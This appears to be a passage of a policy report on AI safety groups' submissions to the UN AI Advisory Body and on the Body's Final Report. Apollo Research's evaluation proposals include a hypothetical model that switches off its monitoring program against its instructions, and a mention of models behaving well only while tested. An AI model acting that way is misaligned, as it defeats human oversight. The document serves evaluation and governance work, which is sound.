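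These figures come to about 0.4% and 0.05% per decade if spread evenly over the decades to 2100. On Jones's baseline assumptions, the first would justify spending between 5 and 6% of GDP a year, and the second would justify none. An even spread is crude, because the danger may be concentrated in a few years. Still, the comparison shows that the words "cost-effective" reintroduce the disagreement that the precautionary principle was meant to avoid.

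Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on such numbers, because no past event is similar enough to supply a base rate and no established theory can replace one. They also argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they give limits on open models as an example. One reader replied under their essay that the same uncertainty prevents anyone from showing that the risk is negligible.

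The reply is fair, but it does not settle who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want restrictions. Supporters of precaution would shift at least some of it to those who want to delay restrictions, because a government can lift an unnecessary restriction later but cannot reverse an extinction. That asymmetry is real, though caution can also do permanent harm. If a restriction delays a new medicine by five years, patients who needed it may die in that time. The Body had raised a similar worry about "missed uses" of AI in schools.

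The argument therefore supports some of the researchers' requests better than others. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and crisis simulations do. A conditional commitment has few drawbacks until someone crosses the threshold, but the pause that follows is the kind of restriction they oppose. Keeping model weights private has drawbacks from the first day, so justifying it requires either a fairly high estimate of the risk or evidence about a particular model.

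### Pandemics, climate and nuclear war

The comparison with other large threats is meant to show that governments already act without agreed odds, and it does this quite well for nuclear war. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Elliott Thornley, a signatory of the submission, put the risk of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century at around 3%, while Ord puts it at about 5%. Nobody can check either figure against past cases, but few people would call it unreasonable to plan for such a war.

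The comparison is weaker on evidence. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens already exist, as Shulman and Thornley acknowledge, but human-level AI did not when they wrote. They call the AI estimates "the most speculative" of the three. Historians can study the Cuban Missile Crisis and doctors the influenza of 1918, while climate scientists have a physical theory and more than a century of temperature records. In 2024 researchers had examples of AI systems pursuing unintended goals in games and simulations, but none was close to catastrophic.

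Governments face a similar gap in monitoring. The researchers wrote that proper governance would allow each of these threats to be "monitored, evaluated, and mitigated". Inspectors can count warheads, and stations can measure carbon dioxide in the air, but there was no agreed measure of how close an AI system was to escaping control. This is a stronger argument for funding better tests than for setting strict limits before those tests exist.

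Climate is also an awkward precedent for the principle. States accepted in the 1992 Rio wording that uncertainty was no excuse for delay, but they found other reasons to delay, and global carbon dioxide emissions rose for most of the next three decades.

### AI systems that might matter morally

The researchers applied similar reasoning to harm done to AI systems. They asked the Body to consider that future systems might be conscious, sentient or capable of agency, and so might have moral standing, meaning that their interests would count for their own sake. They wanted systems evaluated for signs of these capacities, and attention to the welfare of any with a realistic chance of moral standing. They also proposed that AI be governed "inclusively and for the benefit of all", dropping "by and" from the Body's wording because infants, animals and perhaps some AI systems cannot take part in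 governance. As evidence, they cited surveys in which only 9.69% of philosophers of mind rejected consciousness in future AI and 3.03% of consciousness scientists denied that machines could ever have it, though not ruling out consciousness is different from expecting it. Protecting AI welfare also makes the safety requests harder to carry out. The researchers acknowledged that deleting a dangerous system, or monitoring it closely enough to keep people safe, might wrong it if it had moral standing, and they did not say which concern should prevail.

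## Apollo Research and other safety groups before the Advisory Body, 2023–2024

The researchers at the Global Priorities Institute mostly wanted the Advisory Body to change what it wrote about risk. Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI systems for deception, used the same consultation to propose a new UN institution. It based the proposal on the functions the Body wanted international AI governance to perform.

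### The seven functions

The *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* listed seven functions and left open whether one institution or a network should carry them out. It also estimated how long each kind of work would take to set up.

| Function | What the Body had in mind | Months to set up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess AI's direction and effects | Expert reports about every six months, similar to the climate panel's | 6–12 |
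| 2. Make national rules work together | A global framework endorsed at the UN | 6–24 |
| 3. Harmonise standards, safety and risk management | Common standards; links between AI safety institutes | 12–24 |
| 4. Help people develop and use AI for economic and social benefit | Rules on data, testing, liability and disputes | 12–24 |
| 5. Share talent, computing power, data and open models | Pooled resources, as in the physics laboratory CERN | 12–24 |
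| 6. Monitor risks, report incidents, coordinate emergency response | A global capacity to spot disruptions and respond quickly | 36 |
| 7. Secure compliance and accountability | Norms, reporting by states, perhaps binding rules | 24–36 |

The list runs roughly from soft functions, such as research, to hard ones, such as enforcement. Groups worried about catastrophe have the most to gain from the last two, which the Body expected to take longest. Even if governments had started at once, they would not have had the emergency response function until about the end of 2026.

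The UN AI Advisory Body wanted states to enforce binding norms on AI because it thought self-regulation was not enough, but it was tentative about binding rules at the global level. Although its press release listed "developing binding accountability norms" among the functions, the Body wrote only, under the seventh function in the report, that it could not rule out a need for legally binding norms and enforcement worldwide.

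Apollo was much bolder about research. It thought that within 6 to 12 months an institution could be rating existing and upcoming models on a scale from "untenable" to low or no risk. The ratings would require tests that reliably tell dangerous models from harmless ones, and much of Apollo's submission is about how far the field was from having them.

### Capabilities, propensities and alignment

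Apollo Research (2024) sent the Body a ten-page document on 30 March, the day before the deadline. It listed loss of control beside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers as something to test for, but did not ask for a statement on extinction. It called deception a "horizontal layer" because a system that deceives people can make other dangers worse and hide them. For example, a model that can help design a virus is more dangerous if it can conceal that ability from its testers.

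Apollo uses "evaluation" to mean any systematic measurement of an AI system's properties, and it distinguishes three of them. A capability is something the system can do, and a propensity is how likely the system is to do it across different situations. Alignment is the degree to which the system tends to do what people intend.

An AI assistant that manages a company's email shows the difference between capability and propensity. If it can write a convincing message in the finance director's name when told to, it has the capability to forge messages. If it sometimes does so unprompted to get an invoice paid faster, it also has the propensity, and it is misaligned to that extent because nobody intended it to forge messages.

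Alignment is therefore a judgement about propensities and needs no separate kind of measurement. It also depends on whose intentions count. Apollo's example is a system that completes a task as intended by the developers who trained it or by whoever gave it instructions. A surveillance system that tracks dissidents as intended would therefore do well on alignment. A government that wants to know whether a model is safe for the public would also have to ask about the developer's aims.

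Apollo divides the testing into red-teaming, in which testers search for a particular ability, and benchmarking, in which they estimate how often a behaviour occurs over a range of typical inputs. One success in red-teaming proves that the ability exists, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right prompt. Benchmarking can miss bad behaviour, because a system that recognises a test can behave well until it ends. Apollo was also working on "white-box" evaluations, which draw on a model's internal workings and might catch such a system. Testers need the developer to give them access to those workings, and Apollo did not ask the UN to require it.

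### Why one test before release is not enough

Most evaluations in early 2024 took place before a company released its model. Apollo wanted researchers to study how to test a system throughout its life, because the system and its surroundings keep changing after release. The developer may update the system, and small updates can add up to a large change. The system's "available affordances" may also change. Apollo uses this term for the resources and opportunities that let a system affect the world, such as internet access or a new set of data. A model that could only answer questions when tested may be able to send money a year later, even if nobody has altered it.

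It is hard to decide which changes call for a new test. Developers could hardly repeat every evaluation after every minor update. If they repeated them only after a "substantial change", each country could define the phrase differently, and Apollo warned that less scrupulous companies would exploit the gaps. It wanted an international body to help close them but did not propose a definition.

### A UN AI Observatory

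Apollo named this body the UN AI Observatory, after the observatories that track the weather or the stars. The idea came partly from the Advisory Body, whose Interim Report had already mentioned a "global analytical observatory function". But the Advisory Body wanted to study AI's effects on areas such as jobs, education and public health, while Apollo was thinking of safety tests and accidents.

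Apollo's footnotes link each recommendation to the numbered functions.

| Function | Work for the Observatory | Work for others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | Connect researchers with funding and computing power; hold a yearly conference on evaluations | Researchers, governments and companies develop better tests |
| 3 | Run a protected channel between national testing bodies and share their findings | AI safety institutes carry out the tests; countries adapt their own rules |
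| 6 | Keep a database of harms, near misses and incidents; assess threats; coordinate responses | Companies and national databases supply the reports; governments act |

The first recommendation deals most directly with the Body's hope of rating models within a year. Apollo wanted the conference to discuss whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and whether it gives the same result when repeated with, for example, a differently worded prompt. It warned that unreliable tests could lead governments to put a system in the wrong risk class or let an unsafe one onto the market. The warning is sound, though Apollo would itself benefit from a larger evaluation field.

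Apollo justified the second recommendation partly by forecasting that some countries would still lack robust testing in five years' time. A ministry in such a country could at least receive results from an institute in London or Tokyo. The Body had already suggested a network of AI safety institutes, so Apollo was mainly adding a host for the network and a description of what it would do. More ambitiously, Apollo suggested that the Observatory serve as secretariat for the AI Safety Summits, which Britain had started in 2023. The governments running those summits could choose whom to invite and might not have wanted to give the UN control over invitations.

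Apollo's third recommendation explicitly included near misses in incident reporting, which the Simon Institute's request had left ambiguous. Apollo also suggested bounties for researchers who find flaws, a common practice in cybersecurity, and secure channels for whistleblowers. States would have to consent to these channels, and a company's home government might refuse. Apollo was at least the third submitter to ask for measures on whistleblowers, after a participant in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) consultation and the Simon Institute.

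Apollo did not link any recommendation to the seventh function, compliance. It described the Observatory's remit as "light-touch", and its proposal would not require companies to report accidents. It hoped that the evidence would eventually support licensing across borders, clearer red lines and an international treaty. This order is reasonable, since governments are more likely to accept binding rules once they agree on the facts. But the companies with the most worrying incidents would also have the most reason to keep them out of the database.

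### One test result, from laboratory to regulator

In a hypothetical example, a company in country A develops a model that manages other companies' computer networks. The model's standing instructions forbid it to interfere with a program that monitors its actions. Country A's AI safety institute tests the model before release. After release, a customer in country B connects the model to the internet. The monitor blocks some outside connections, so the model now has more to gain by switching the monitor off. Country B's institute runs the test again.

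| What the institute measures | Setting | Runs in which the model switches off the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, before release | Testers tell it to | 80 of 100 |
| Propensity, before release | An ordinary task, no internet access | 0 of 100 |
| Propensity, after release | The same task, with internet access | 6 of 100 |

The first row shows that the model can defeat the monitor. The second row offers only limited reassurance, because a model that switches off its monitor in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of getting through 100 runs without doing so (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). If customers ran that model 10,000 times a day, it would switch off its monitor about 100 times daily.

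In the third row, the model disobeys its instructions in six runs, which is a failure of alignment. The change is unlikely to be due to chance. If internet access made no difference, the probability that all six cases would fall in the second batch of 100 runs is about 1.4%. The institutes would still have to check that the model had not mistaken the monitor for a fault. Apollo wanted researchers to work on this kind of question about accuracy.

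With an Observatory, the result could then travel as follows:

1. Country B's institute sends its result and the details of the test through the protected channel.
2. Institutes in A and C repeat the test and get similar results.
3. The Observatory searches its database and finds a near miss in country D, where a hospital engineer noticed that the monitor was off and restarted it.
4. It warns every government, including those with no institute of their own.
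5. Country A orders the developer to block internet access, and country B suspends sales. Country D has no AI regulator and can only ask the company to help.

Apollo's example of a coordinated response is withdrawing a system from the market in other regions after it has caused significant harm in one. The Observatory could make this much faster, because without it country D might treat its near miss as an isolated fault. But each government would still need the legal power to act, and country A might delay to protect a company that employs thousands of its citizens. If the developer had published the model's weights, nobody could withdraw the copies already downloaded.

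### The short papers of 2023

The Advisory Body had received advice on institutions before it began writing the Interim Report. The UN collected short papers in August and September 2023 and sent them to a planning committee, which was to use them as background for the Body, with the authors' names attached.

An author at a firm in Africa wrote one of the papers and later published an adapted version, *Fundamental Challenges in AI Governance*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others, and many of its members consider catastrophe from AI one of the most important problems. The author wanted to take existential risk seriously in a way that readers without that background could accept, so the paper focuses mainly on misuse, such as bioweapons and cyberattacks, and includes AI acting beyond human control as a further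 possibility.

The author asked the Body to consider whether an international institution should govern AI and referred it to a review of existing proposals. This request was very cautious because it left the answer to the Body. The author also made two more specific suggestions, that the Body consider whether companies should need a licence before they deploy a system, and whether someone should track computing power around the world as governments track nuclear weapons. Tracking chips would be harder than tracking weapons, since companies use chips for many ordinary purposes and a large data centre can contain many thousands. It would also do little about a dangerous model that others can download, a problem the author raised separately.

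In a postscript, the author argued that many steps towards effective global governance are the same however one describes the danger. The Simon Institute had made a similar case for shared remedies. The author's argument has a similar limit, because a regulator that issues licences has to decide which dangers a system must be safe from.

### A mixed group's answer

The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the United Nations on Global AI Governance* (2023) is a useful comparison because its 17 signatories had different main concerns. The Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, convened the group. Jaan Tallinn of FLI signed in a personal capacity, as did Inioluwa Deborah Raji, known for research on bias in facial recognition. The signatories agreed that both present harms and "neglected risks on the horizon" needed urgent attention.

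They were much more sceptical of new institutions than Apollo was. They wrote that no single institution could "solve" AI governance and that building one on a global scale takes a long time. In their view, before founding anything, the UN should review what existing organisations could do with a wider mandate. It should also list the gaps and overlaps, survey who already works on each subject, and then work out where it could add most.

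Apollo's Observatory does fairly well on this test, though some parts do better than others. Apollo named existing AI observatories run by the OECD, the EU and others, and wrote that, to the best of its knowledge, none performed the functions it proposed. That is plausible for a protected channel between safety institutes, most of which were only months old. It is less plausible for the incident database, because Apollo cited two existing ones, from the OECD and the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group. Apollo wanted to supplement these with reports directly from companies and from countries that keep no database, but the UN might have achieved the same by helping the OECD expand its database.

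The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's model for a stronger system was the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. ICAO sets minimum safety standards for aviation and audits whether states comply, but leaves each state to supervise its own airlines. An AI equivalent would check whether, say, Brazil's regulator is competent to inspect developers, and other countries could then accept Brazil's findings without repeating the inspections. Countries could keep their own priorities above the common minimum. The Simon Institute's proposal on interoperable standards lacked such a minimum, and Apollo's proposal did not include audits of states.

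For AI, the hard part would be writing the minimum standard. Aviation authorities can draw on decades of accident investigations, whereas Apollo warned that AI testers could not yet be confident in their own measurements. ICAO audits also matter because a country can restrict flights from a state with poor oversight. Software is harder to keep out, especially if anyone can download it.

Two of the signatories, Tallinn and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, joined the Advisory Body less than a month after the group sent its paper. The Body's Interim Report resembles the paper in some respects. It mentions ICAO several times and draws on a "gap-analysis" of nine current initiatives. Both ideas were common enough that the Body could have arrived at them without the paper. The Body disagreed with the paper on the main question. It agreed that existing institutions should do more, but wrote that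 this was "not enough" and that a new structure should take on coordination and supervision.

### The appeals on the Effective Altruism Forum

Several people on the Effective Altruism Forum encouraged others to write to the UN. *Call for Papers on Global AI Governance from the UN* (Leong, 2023), posted on 20 August 2023, is a copy of the UN's LinkedIn announcement. Readers had about six weeks to write a paper.

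Another post, *UN Secretary General recognises existential threat from AI*, made a more urgent appeal, asking everyone who considered AI the most pressing issue to send the UN their best solution in 2,000 words and calling this a small task with potentially high leverage. Its author was encouraged by a June 2023 press conference at which Guterres said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war, and that "we must take those warnings seriously". The author hoped that governments would treat AI like biological and nuclear weapons.

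The author had some reason for optimism, because Guterres had spoken more plainly than his Advisory Body would in December. But Guterres also said that generative AI must not distract from the damage digital technology was already doing.

The third appeal, *Help the UN design global governance structures for AI* (Wiaterek, 2024), came after the Interim Report and asked readers to fill in the online form by 31 March. Wiaterek's reasons were that the Body might influence the UN's development agenda and its advice to individual countries, and that people from the "Global Majority" (most of the world outside the rich countries) needed an active role. She did not mention catastrophic or existential risk.

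It is hard to say how many submissions these posts produced, because the UN AI Advisory Body's draft slides do not list authors. The slides report more than 250 written submissions from 43 countries, as well as more than 100 papers, at least 40 consultations and more than 340 responses to a poll on risk. A person who spent a weekend on the form was therefore one of many sources of advice.

One reader, Hugo Wong, posted his comments on the Interim Report under Wiaterek's appeal the day before the deadline, with a few sentences under each of the form's headings. He wanted designers to build safeguards and fail-safes into AI systems from the start, and he asked the Body to define any new institution's authority to enforce its decisions. The second request was fair, since it concerned the seventh function, which the Body had described most vaguely.

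His most practical suggestion was a global system for reporting AI harms, modelled on the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for the side effects of medicines. Doctors and patients can report a suspected reaction to the FDA without proving that the drug caused it, and officials look for patterns worth investigating. Drug companies must pass on the serious reports they receive. An AI version with both features would address a weakness in Apollo's database, which relied on companies to volunteer information.

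## What the Advisory Body's Final Report said

The UN AI Advisory Body published its Final Report in September 2024, about six months after the researchers and Apollo sent their comments. The report mentions human extinction only as a fear that others had expressed, and it does not recommend an agency with power over AI developers. But it names the prospect of uncontrollable AI as a possible reason to create one later, which is closer to the safety groups' concerns than anything in the Global Digital Compact.

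### The consultation

The Body reported receiving more than 250 written submissions from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. It also held 18 "deep dives", expert meetings on single subjects, with more than 500 participants in all. It polled about 350 experts on AI's risks and 120 on its opportunities, and met governments, UN agencies and others more than 40 times. One of its draft slides lists over 2,000 stakeholders consulted.

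The researchers at the Global Priorities Institute had asked the Body to add existential risk to the topics it would study closely, but it did not. Its deep dives covered education, children, agriculture, gender, health, the environment and faith communities, among other subjects. Those closest to the researchers' concerns were on peace and security, technical standards and open-source AI. The first deep dive took place on 29 March 2024, two days before the online form was due to close, so the Body had probably chosen most of the topics before it could read the request.

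### Seven recommendations

The UN AI Advisory Body recommended:

1. an independent scientific panel, to report every year, publish quarterly digests on how AI could serve the UN's development goals, and issue extra reports when new risks emerge;
2. a policy dialogue between governments and other stakeholders, twice a year;
3. a standards exchange, to keep a register of definitions and standards for measuring AI systems and to find gaps;
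4. a network of centres offering training, computing power and data;
5. a global fund for AI, to which companies could also contribute in kind;
6. a framework for AI training data, including common standards on where the data comes from;
7. a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, to support the other six.

The safety groups had the most to gain from the first three. The extra reports on new risks resemble the early-warning role that states had cut from the Compact's zero draft that spring.

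The network, the fund and the data framework are mainly meant to spread AI's benefits. The Body estimated that AI capacity-building needs between 350 million and 1 billion US dollars a year, but did not give a comparable figure for safety work.

### Extinction and loss of control

The word "extinction" appears in two almost identical passages, one in the executive summary and one near the end. The Body wrote that discussions of AI often "resolve into extremes". It had met people who expected almost unlimited benefits, and others who feared division, unemployment "and even extinction". A footnote in the summary cites the 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Body said it did not know which future was more likely, and that it had focused on near-term opportunities and risks "based on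 science and grounded in fact".

This framing works against the safety groups. Presenting extinction and boundless plenty as two extremes leads a sensible reader to expect something in between and plan for that, even though a government does not have to think extinction likely to prepare for it.

The Final Report does not seem to use the words "existential" or "catastrophic". The researchers had asked the Body to strengthen its one sentence on existential threat, but the Body removed that sentence.

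The report gives more attention to loss of control. The Body wrote that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough "to fully control its outputs or predict its evolution". A footnote on the policy dialogue mentions "prohibitions on the development of uncontainable or uncontrollable AI systems", but only as an example of what participants might debate. Such a prohibition would be the kind of red line the Simon Institute had wanted in the Compact.

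The Body also recalled the 1975 limits on gene-splicing research, which required scientists to match containment to the estimated risk and prohibited some experiments entirely. It thought that AI research might one day need a similar red line, with countries cooperating to enforce it. The precedent suits loss of control because it restricts laboratory work, before anyone has a product to release. In another footnote, the Body warned that red lines would be enforceable only if all countries accepted them and compliance was monitored.

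The Body was much firmer on autonomous weapons. It called clear red lines "essential" and urged states to follow up on calls to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026. About 120 states already supported such a treaty, but a ban on uncontrollable AI had no comparable backing.

The report mentions few other very large harms. Its list of risks includes AI's "interaction with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear systems" as a threat to individuals' health and safety, in the same entry as loneliness and self-driving cars. The list does not distinguish harms by how many people they affect.

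The UN's Scientific Panel was blunter in its preliminary report of 2026. According to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw, the panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping highly autonomous AI under control are lacking.

### What the risk survey asked

The Final Report's main evidence on risk is a survey that the Envoy on Technology's office ran for the UN AI Advisory Body from 13 to 25 May 2024. The 348 respondents, from 68 countries, rated their concern that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months, both for AI as a whole and for 14 kinds of harm. They used a five-point scale from "not concerned" to "very concerned". Overall, 71% were concerned or very concerned.

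| Kind of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to information, such as disinformation | 78% |
| States' use of AI in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from control and ownership of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and others | 72% |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised groups | 67% |
| States' use of AI to harm individuals | 65% |
| Harm to labour, such as unemployment | 52% |
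| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | 42% |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% |

The question on unintended autonomous actions gave loss of human control and deceptive behaviour as examples and excluded autonomous weapons. This question and the one on interactions among systems were the only two on which fewer than half of the experts were concerned.

This is weak evidence that most experts think loss of control is a minor problem, because they were asked only about the 18 months ending in November 2025. An expert who expected a disaster in 2035 could truthfully have answered "not concerned". The experts were also not asked about extinction or for any probabilities, so one who was equally concerned about a near-certain rise in disinformation and a 1% chance of losing control of a powerful system might have given the same answer for both.

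Respondents from outside the UN's Western group gave unintended autonomous actions an average score of 3.28 out of 5, compared with 2.95 among those inside it, one of the largest regional gaps in the survey. This is some evidence against the claim, sometimes made by critics, that loss of control is a preoccupation of rich countries. The figures are only suggestive, because the organisers invited people from their own networks and then asked for referrals, so the respondents are not a random sample of experts in any region.

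MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* later surveyed 272 experts about catastrophic outcomes over five years. The experts judged that, on current trajectories, 18 of 24 areas of AI risk carried at least a 10% probability of such an outcome. The results suggest that the Advisory Body would have had more to say about catastrophe if it had asked about it in its survey. They do not show that experts became more worried, because the respondents, the period and the question all differ from the UN's.

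### Interim text, request and final text

The grades below compare each request with the Final Report.

| Subject | Interim Report | Request | Final Report | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | One heavily qualified sentence | A paragraph stating that many experts expect an existential threat | Some people fear "even extinction" | Absent |
| Precautionary principle | Uncertainty should not cause "governance paralysis" | A guiding principle based on the Rio wording | A mention in a footnote listing existing law | Absent |
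| Open model weights | "Responsible sharing" of open models | A warning that release can be irreversible | Possible workshop on the limits "(if any)" of openness for the most advanced AI | Adopted in weaker form |
| Testing | Common standards; links between safety institutes | Better tests, repeated after release; a protected channel for results | A register of standards for evaluation; money for testing tools | Adopted in weaker form |
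| Incident reporting | A global reporting function | A database that includes near misses | Voluntary sharing of incidents that overstretched state agencies | Adopted in weaker form |
| Emergency preparation | A global capacity to respond, in about three years | Crisis simulations | Lines of communication for times of crisis | Adopted in weaker form |
| Thresholds | A question to the public about triggers for red lines | Agreed pauses if AI passes set thresholds | Three possible triggers for considering an agency | Adopted in weaker form |
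| Agency with monitoring or enforcement powers | Left open | Consider whether an international institution should govern AI | Considered, and not recommended for now | Adopted |

The last grade is less impressive than it looks. A submission to the first call for papers had asked the Body only to consider an institution, and the Body did. Its terms of reference already invited recommendations on a new international agency, so it would presumably have considered one anyway.

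The Interim Report discussed precaution in the main text, but the Final Report mentions it only as one of the environmental law principles that could help anchor a dialogue at the UN. The five guiding principles did not change. The first still contains the words "by and", which the researchers had wanted removed, and the Body did not address the moral standing of AI systems anywhere else.

The Body partly missed the researchers' point about open models. The researchers were worried about weights that anyone can download, but the Body wrote that in most cases open-source models are available through application programming interfaces, so that "the original weights are never changed". Such an interface lets people send requests to a model on the developer's computers, which is how closed models usually work. A chart in the same passage correctly separates access through an interface from downloadable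 models. The Body wanted the scientific panel to coordinate work on degrees of openness, which could clear up the confusion. It also proposed a shared collection of AI models for development projects, but did not suggest testing the models for dangerous abilities before adding them.

The recommended rule on incidents is also narrow. It covers only incidents that overstretch state agencies, so it would exclude a near miss inside a laboratory, which Apollo would have wanted in a database. The Body did suggest a workshop on thresholds for tracking and reporting incidents, where governments could agree on a wider rule.

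None of the researchers' draft sentences seems to appear in the Final Report. Because the researchers had made their requests unusually easy to copy, this is fairly good evidence that their submission had little effect on the report's wording. The submission could still have influenced what the members discussed.

### Why the Body did not recommend an agency

The UN AI Advisory Body gave several reasons for not recommending an agency. It wrote that nobody had yet made the case for one with powers of "reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement", and that member states had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. According to its summary of the feedback, an agency would also need a treaty before it could have those powers. The body wanted proposals that the UN could carry out within a year.

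It also doubted the comparison with nuclear energy that many proposals for an agency rely on. Nuclear programmes need particular materials, which states largely control. The Body also expected that AI weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, would not be expensive to build or difficult to hide.

Governments' reluctance is a reason to think that an agency would fail in 2024, but it is little evidence of whether the world needs one. The treaty argument is stronger, since inspectors cannot enter a company's data centre without a legal right to do so. But the Body's own examples weaken it. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money-laundering, operates without a treaty. Its members review one another, and countries and companies that ignore its recommendations damage their reputations. The Financial Stability Board, which also has no treaty, has monitored systemic risks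 in global finance since 2009. Governments could set up a similar body to monitor severe AI risks, though it could not compel a company to open its models to inspection.

The Body did not rule out an agency for good. It wrote that states might need a stronger institution if AI's risks became "more serious, and more concentrated", and it listed three possible thresholds:

- the prospect that someone will develop uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems;
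- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state;
- signs of "superintelligence", which the Body said that today's systems do not show.

The first threshold is the closest the Body came to the safety groups' position. It is also the vaguest. A "prospect" could be a laboratory result or a forecast, and someone who agreed with the researchers could have argued that the world had already crossed it in 2024. The Body did not say who would decide, except that any formal process would be up to member states.

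It suggested that experts keep watch in the meantime, and that the scientific panel could commission research on the question for its quarterly digests. But the first recommendation reserves those digests for ways AI could help with development. The research would have fit more naturally in the yearly report or the extra reports on new risks.

The Body also warned that if states wait for a threat to emerge, their response may come too late. Yet under its plan, states would agree that a threshold is near, then negotiate, and only then build an institution. This process can be slow. In the Body's own example, states first limited chemical weapons in 1899 but did not agree a full ban until 1993. A group worried about loss of control could reasonably ask for treaty talks to start before the threshold is in sight.

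### Emergency response and binding accountability

According to the UN AI Advisory Body, the feedback largely confirmed the need for the seven functions proposed in its Interim Report. But respondents said the case for institutions to carry out the "harder" functions, such as verification and enforcement, had not been made.

Neither the sixth function, which included emergency response, nor the seventh, on compliance and accountability, became a separate recommendation. The voluntary sharing of incidents, a small part of the sixth, became part of the dialogue. The rest moved to a list of what a future agency might do, which includes investigating incidents, verifying that states keep their obligations, and coordinating "emergency responses and remedies for harm". The Final Report no longer gives a date for the emergency function, which now depends on an agency that may never be created.

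Besides the weapons treaty, the Body wanted binding commitments against deepfakes and "binding norms" for the people who design and use AI products. It was reluctant mainly about creating a new global institution to enforce such rules.

### Submissions that pulled the other way

Many respondents cared more about other problems than about catastrophe. The UN AI Advisory Body summarised views by sector without naming the respondents, so outsiders cannot match most comments to particular organisations. The summary does not mention extinction or loss of control.

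Of the five guiding principles, the one that ties AI governance to the UN Charter and human rights law was the most popular in every sector. Respondents wanted ways to hold people to account for discriminatory AI, remedies for those it harms, and limits on the power of large technology companies. The Body agreed that human rights "must be at the centre of AI governance" and wrote that they would also guide which risks the scientific panel assesses.

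This is a mixed result for the safety groups. Human rights law can apply to catastrophes, since an engineered pandemic would violate the right to life on an enormous scale. But it developed around people who suffer a wrong and can seek a remedy, so it offers less guidance on risks that have not yet harmed anyone, or on generations that extinction would prevent from existing.

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the Hertie School in Berlin, insists on the responsibility of those who build and use AI. On that view, the researchers were wrong to make AI the subject of their claim that it "will pose" an existential threat. People choose to train a model, give it access to the internet and keep it running, and talking about AI as a threat in its own right can make those choices look like natural events. Bryson had also argued earlier that people should avoid building AI systems to which they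 would owe moral duties, while the researchers had asked how to treat such systems if they come to exist.

In its Final Report, the Advisory Body worried that fewer and fewer people would be held accountable for harm caused by decisions they had automated. It suggested debating a rule that every AI system be transparent enough for its effects to be traced to a legally responsible person or company. It also listed untraceable systems as one of the three thresholds for creating an agency.

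Companies often stressed existing regulation and the need to keep AI markets competitive. Businesses, including small ones in developing countries, also complained that inconsistent standards raised their costs. The standards exchange would help them, and could also help the safety groups if the common standards covered dangerous abilities. The Body did not recommend an agency, which suited companies that preferred existing rules, but the reasons it gave were governments' lack of interest and the weak case for creating one.

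The safety groups wrote to the same deadline as these respondents, so they could not answer them directly. They had, however, already replied to some of the same positions:

- On human rights, the Simon Institute had argued that present harms and loss of control share some of their causes, so that work on one helps with the other.
- On responsibility, it had pointed out that liability is hard to establish when nobody can explain what a model did. This supports Bryson's demand but suggests that the demand is not enough without better tools for examining models.
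- On reliance on existing rules, the Future of Life Institute had warned that developers share what they know about risk selectively.

Some respondents wanted a stronger institution than the safety groups did. The Body reports requests for a new entity with "muscle and teeth", apparently from international and civil society organisations, whereas Apollo had wanted a "light-touch" observatory. Organisations that want to punish discrimination and those that want to prevent loss of control may both need an institution that can make companies comply, even if they disagree about which danger matters more.

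### The members as another route

A group could also reach the Advisory Body through its members. The Secretary-General chose them from nominations by states and from a public call. The United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* puts the membership at 39 people from 33 countries, selected from over 2,000 nominations. A member could argue for a sentence over several months of meetings, while people who filled in the form were limited to 3,000 characters under each heading.

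People from companies and rights advocates also sat on the Advisory Body. James Manyika of Google was one of the two co-chairs, and Mira Murati of OpenAI and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft were members. Other members included Abeba Birhane, who studies bias in the data used to train AI, and Nighat Dad, a digital rights lawyer from Pakistan.

The Final Report lists Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute as a member of the UN AI Advisory Body. The Body did not publish who argued for what, and it described the text as a majority consensus, so he may have disagreed with parts of it, including the decision on an agency. At least three members, Tallinn, Manyika and the Chinese AI researcher Zeng Yi, had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, but the Body attributed the fear of extinction to people it met in its consultations.

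The first threshold for an agency refers to "uncontrollable or uncontainable" AI. That phrase was already in the Interim Report of December 2023, before the online form opened, so it must have come from a member, the Body's staff or an earlier source. Tallinn could have proposed it, but so could Zeng or someone in the secretariat.

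## Submissions on the Scientific Panel and the resolution that created it, 2025

In the Compact, states promised a Scientific Panel without deciding who would sit on it or how it would work. They settled those questions in resolution 79/325, after seven months of talks in 2025. The most detailed proposal from a group concerned with advanced AI came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The resolution matches that proposal on how the UN chooses members and on a yearly report. The initiative also wanted to bar people with industry ties, but the resolution does not do this, and it does not mention loss of control.

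### What states had to decide

Governments are more likely to trust a panel if they choose its members, but they may prefer loyal officials to good scientists. The Secretary-General could choose faster and on merit, but a government that disliked a finding could then dismiss it as the work of his appointees.

Independence from companies was an equally difficult issue. Many of the people who understand frontier AI best work for the firms that build it, so a panel that excludes them loses some of their knowledge. If they are included, people may suspect them of playing down the dangers of their employers' products.

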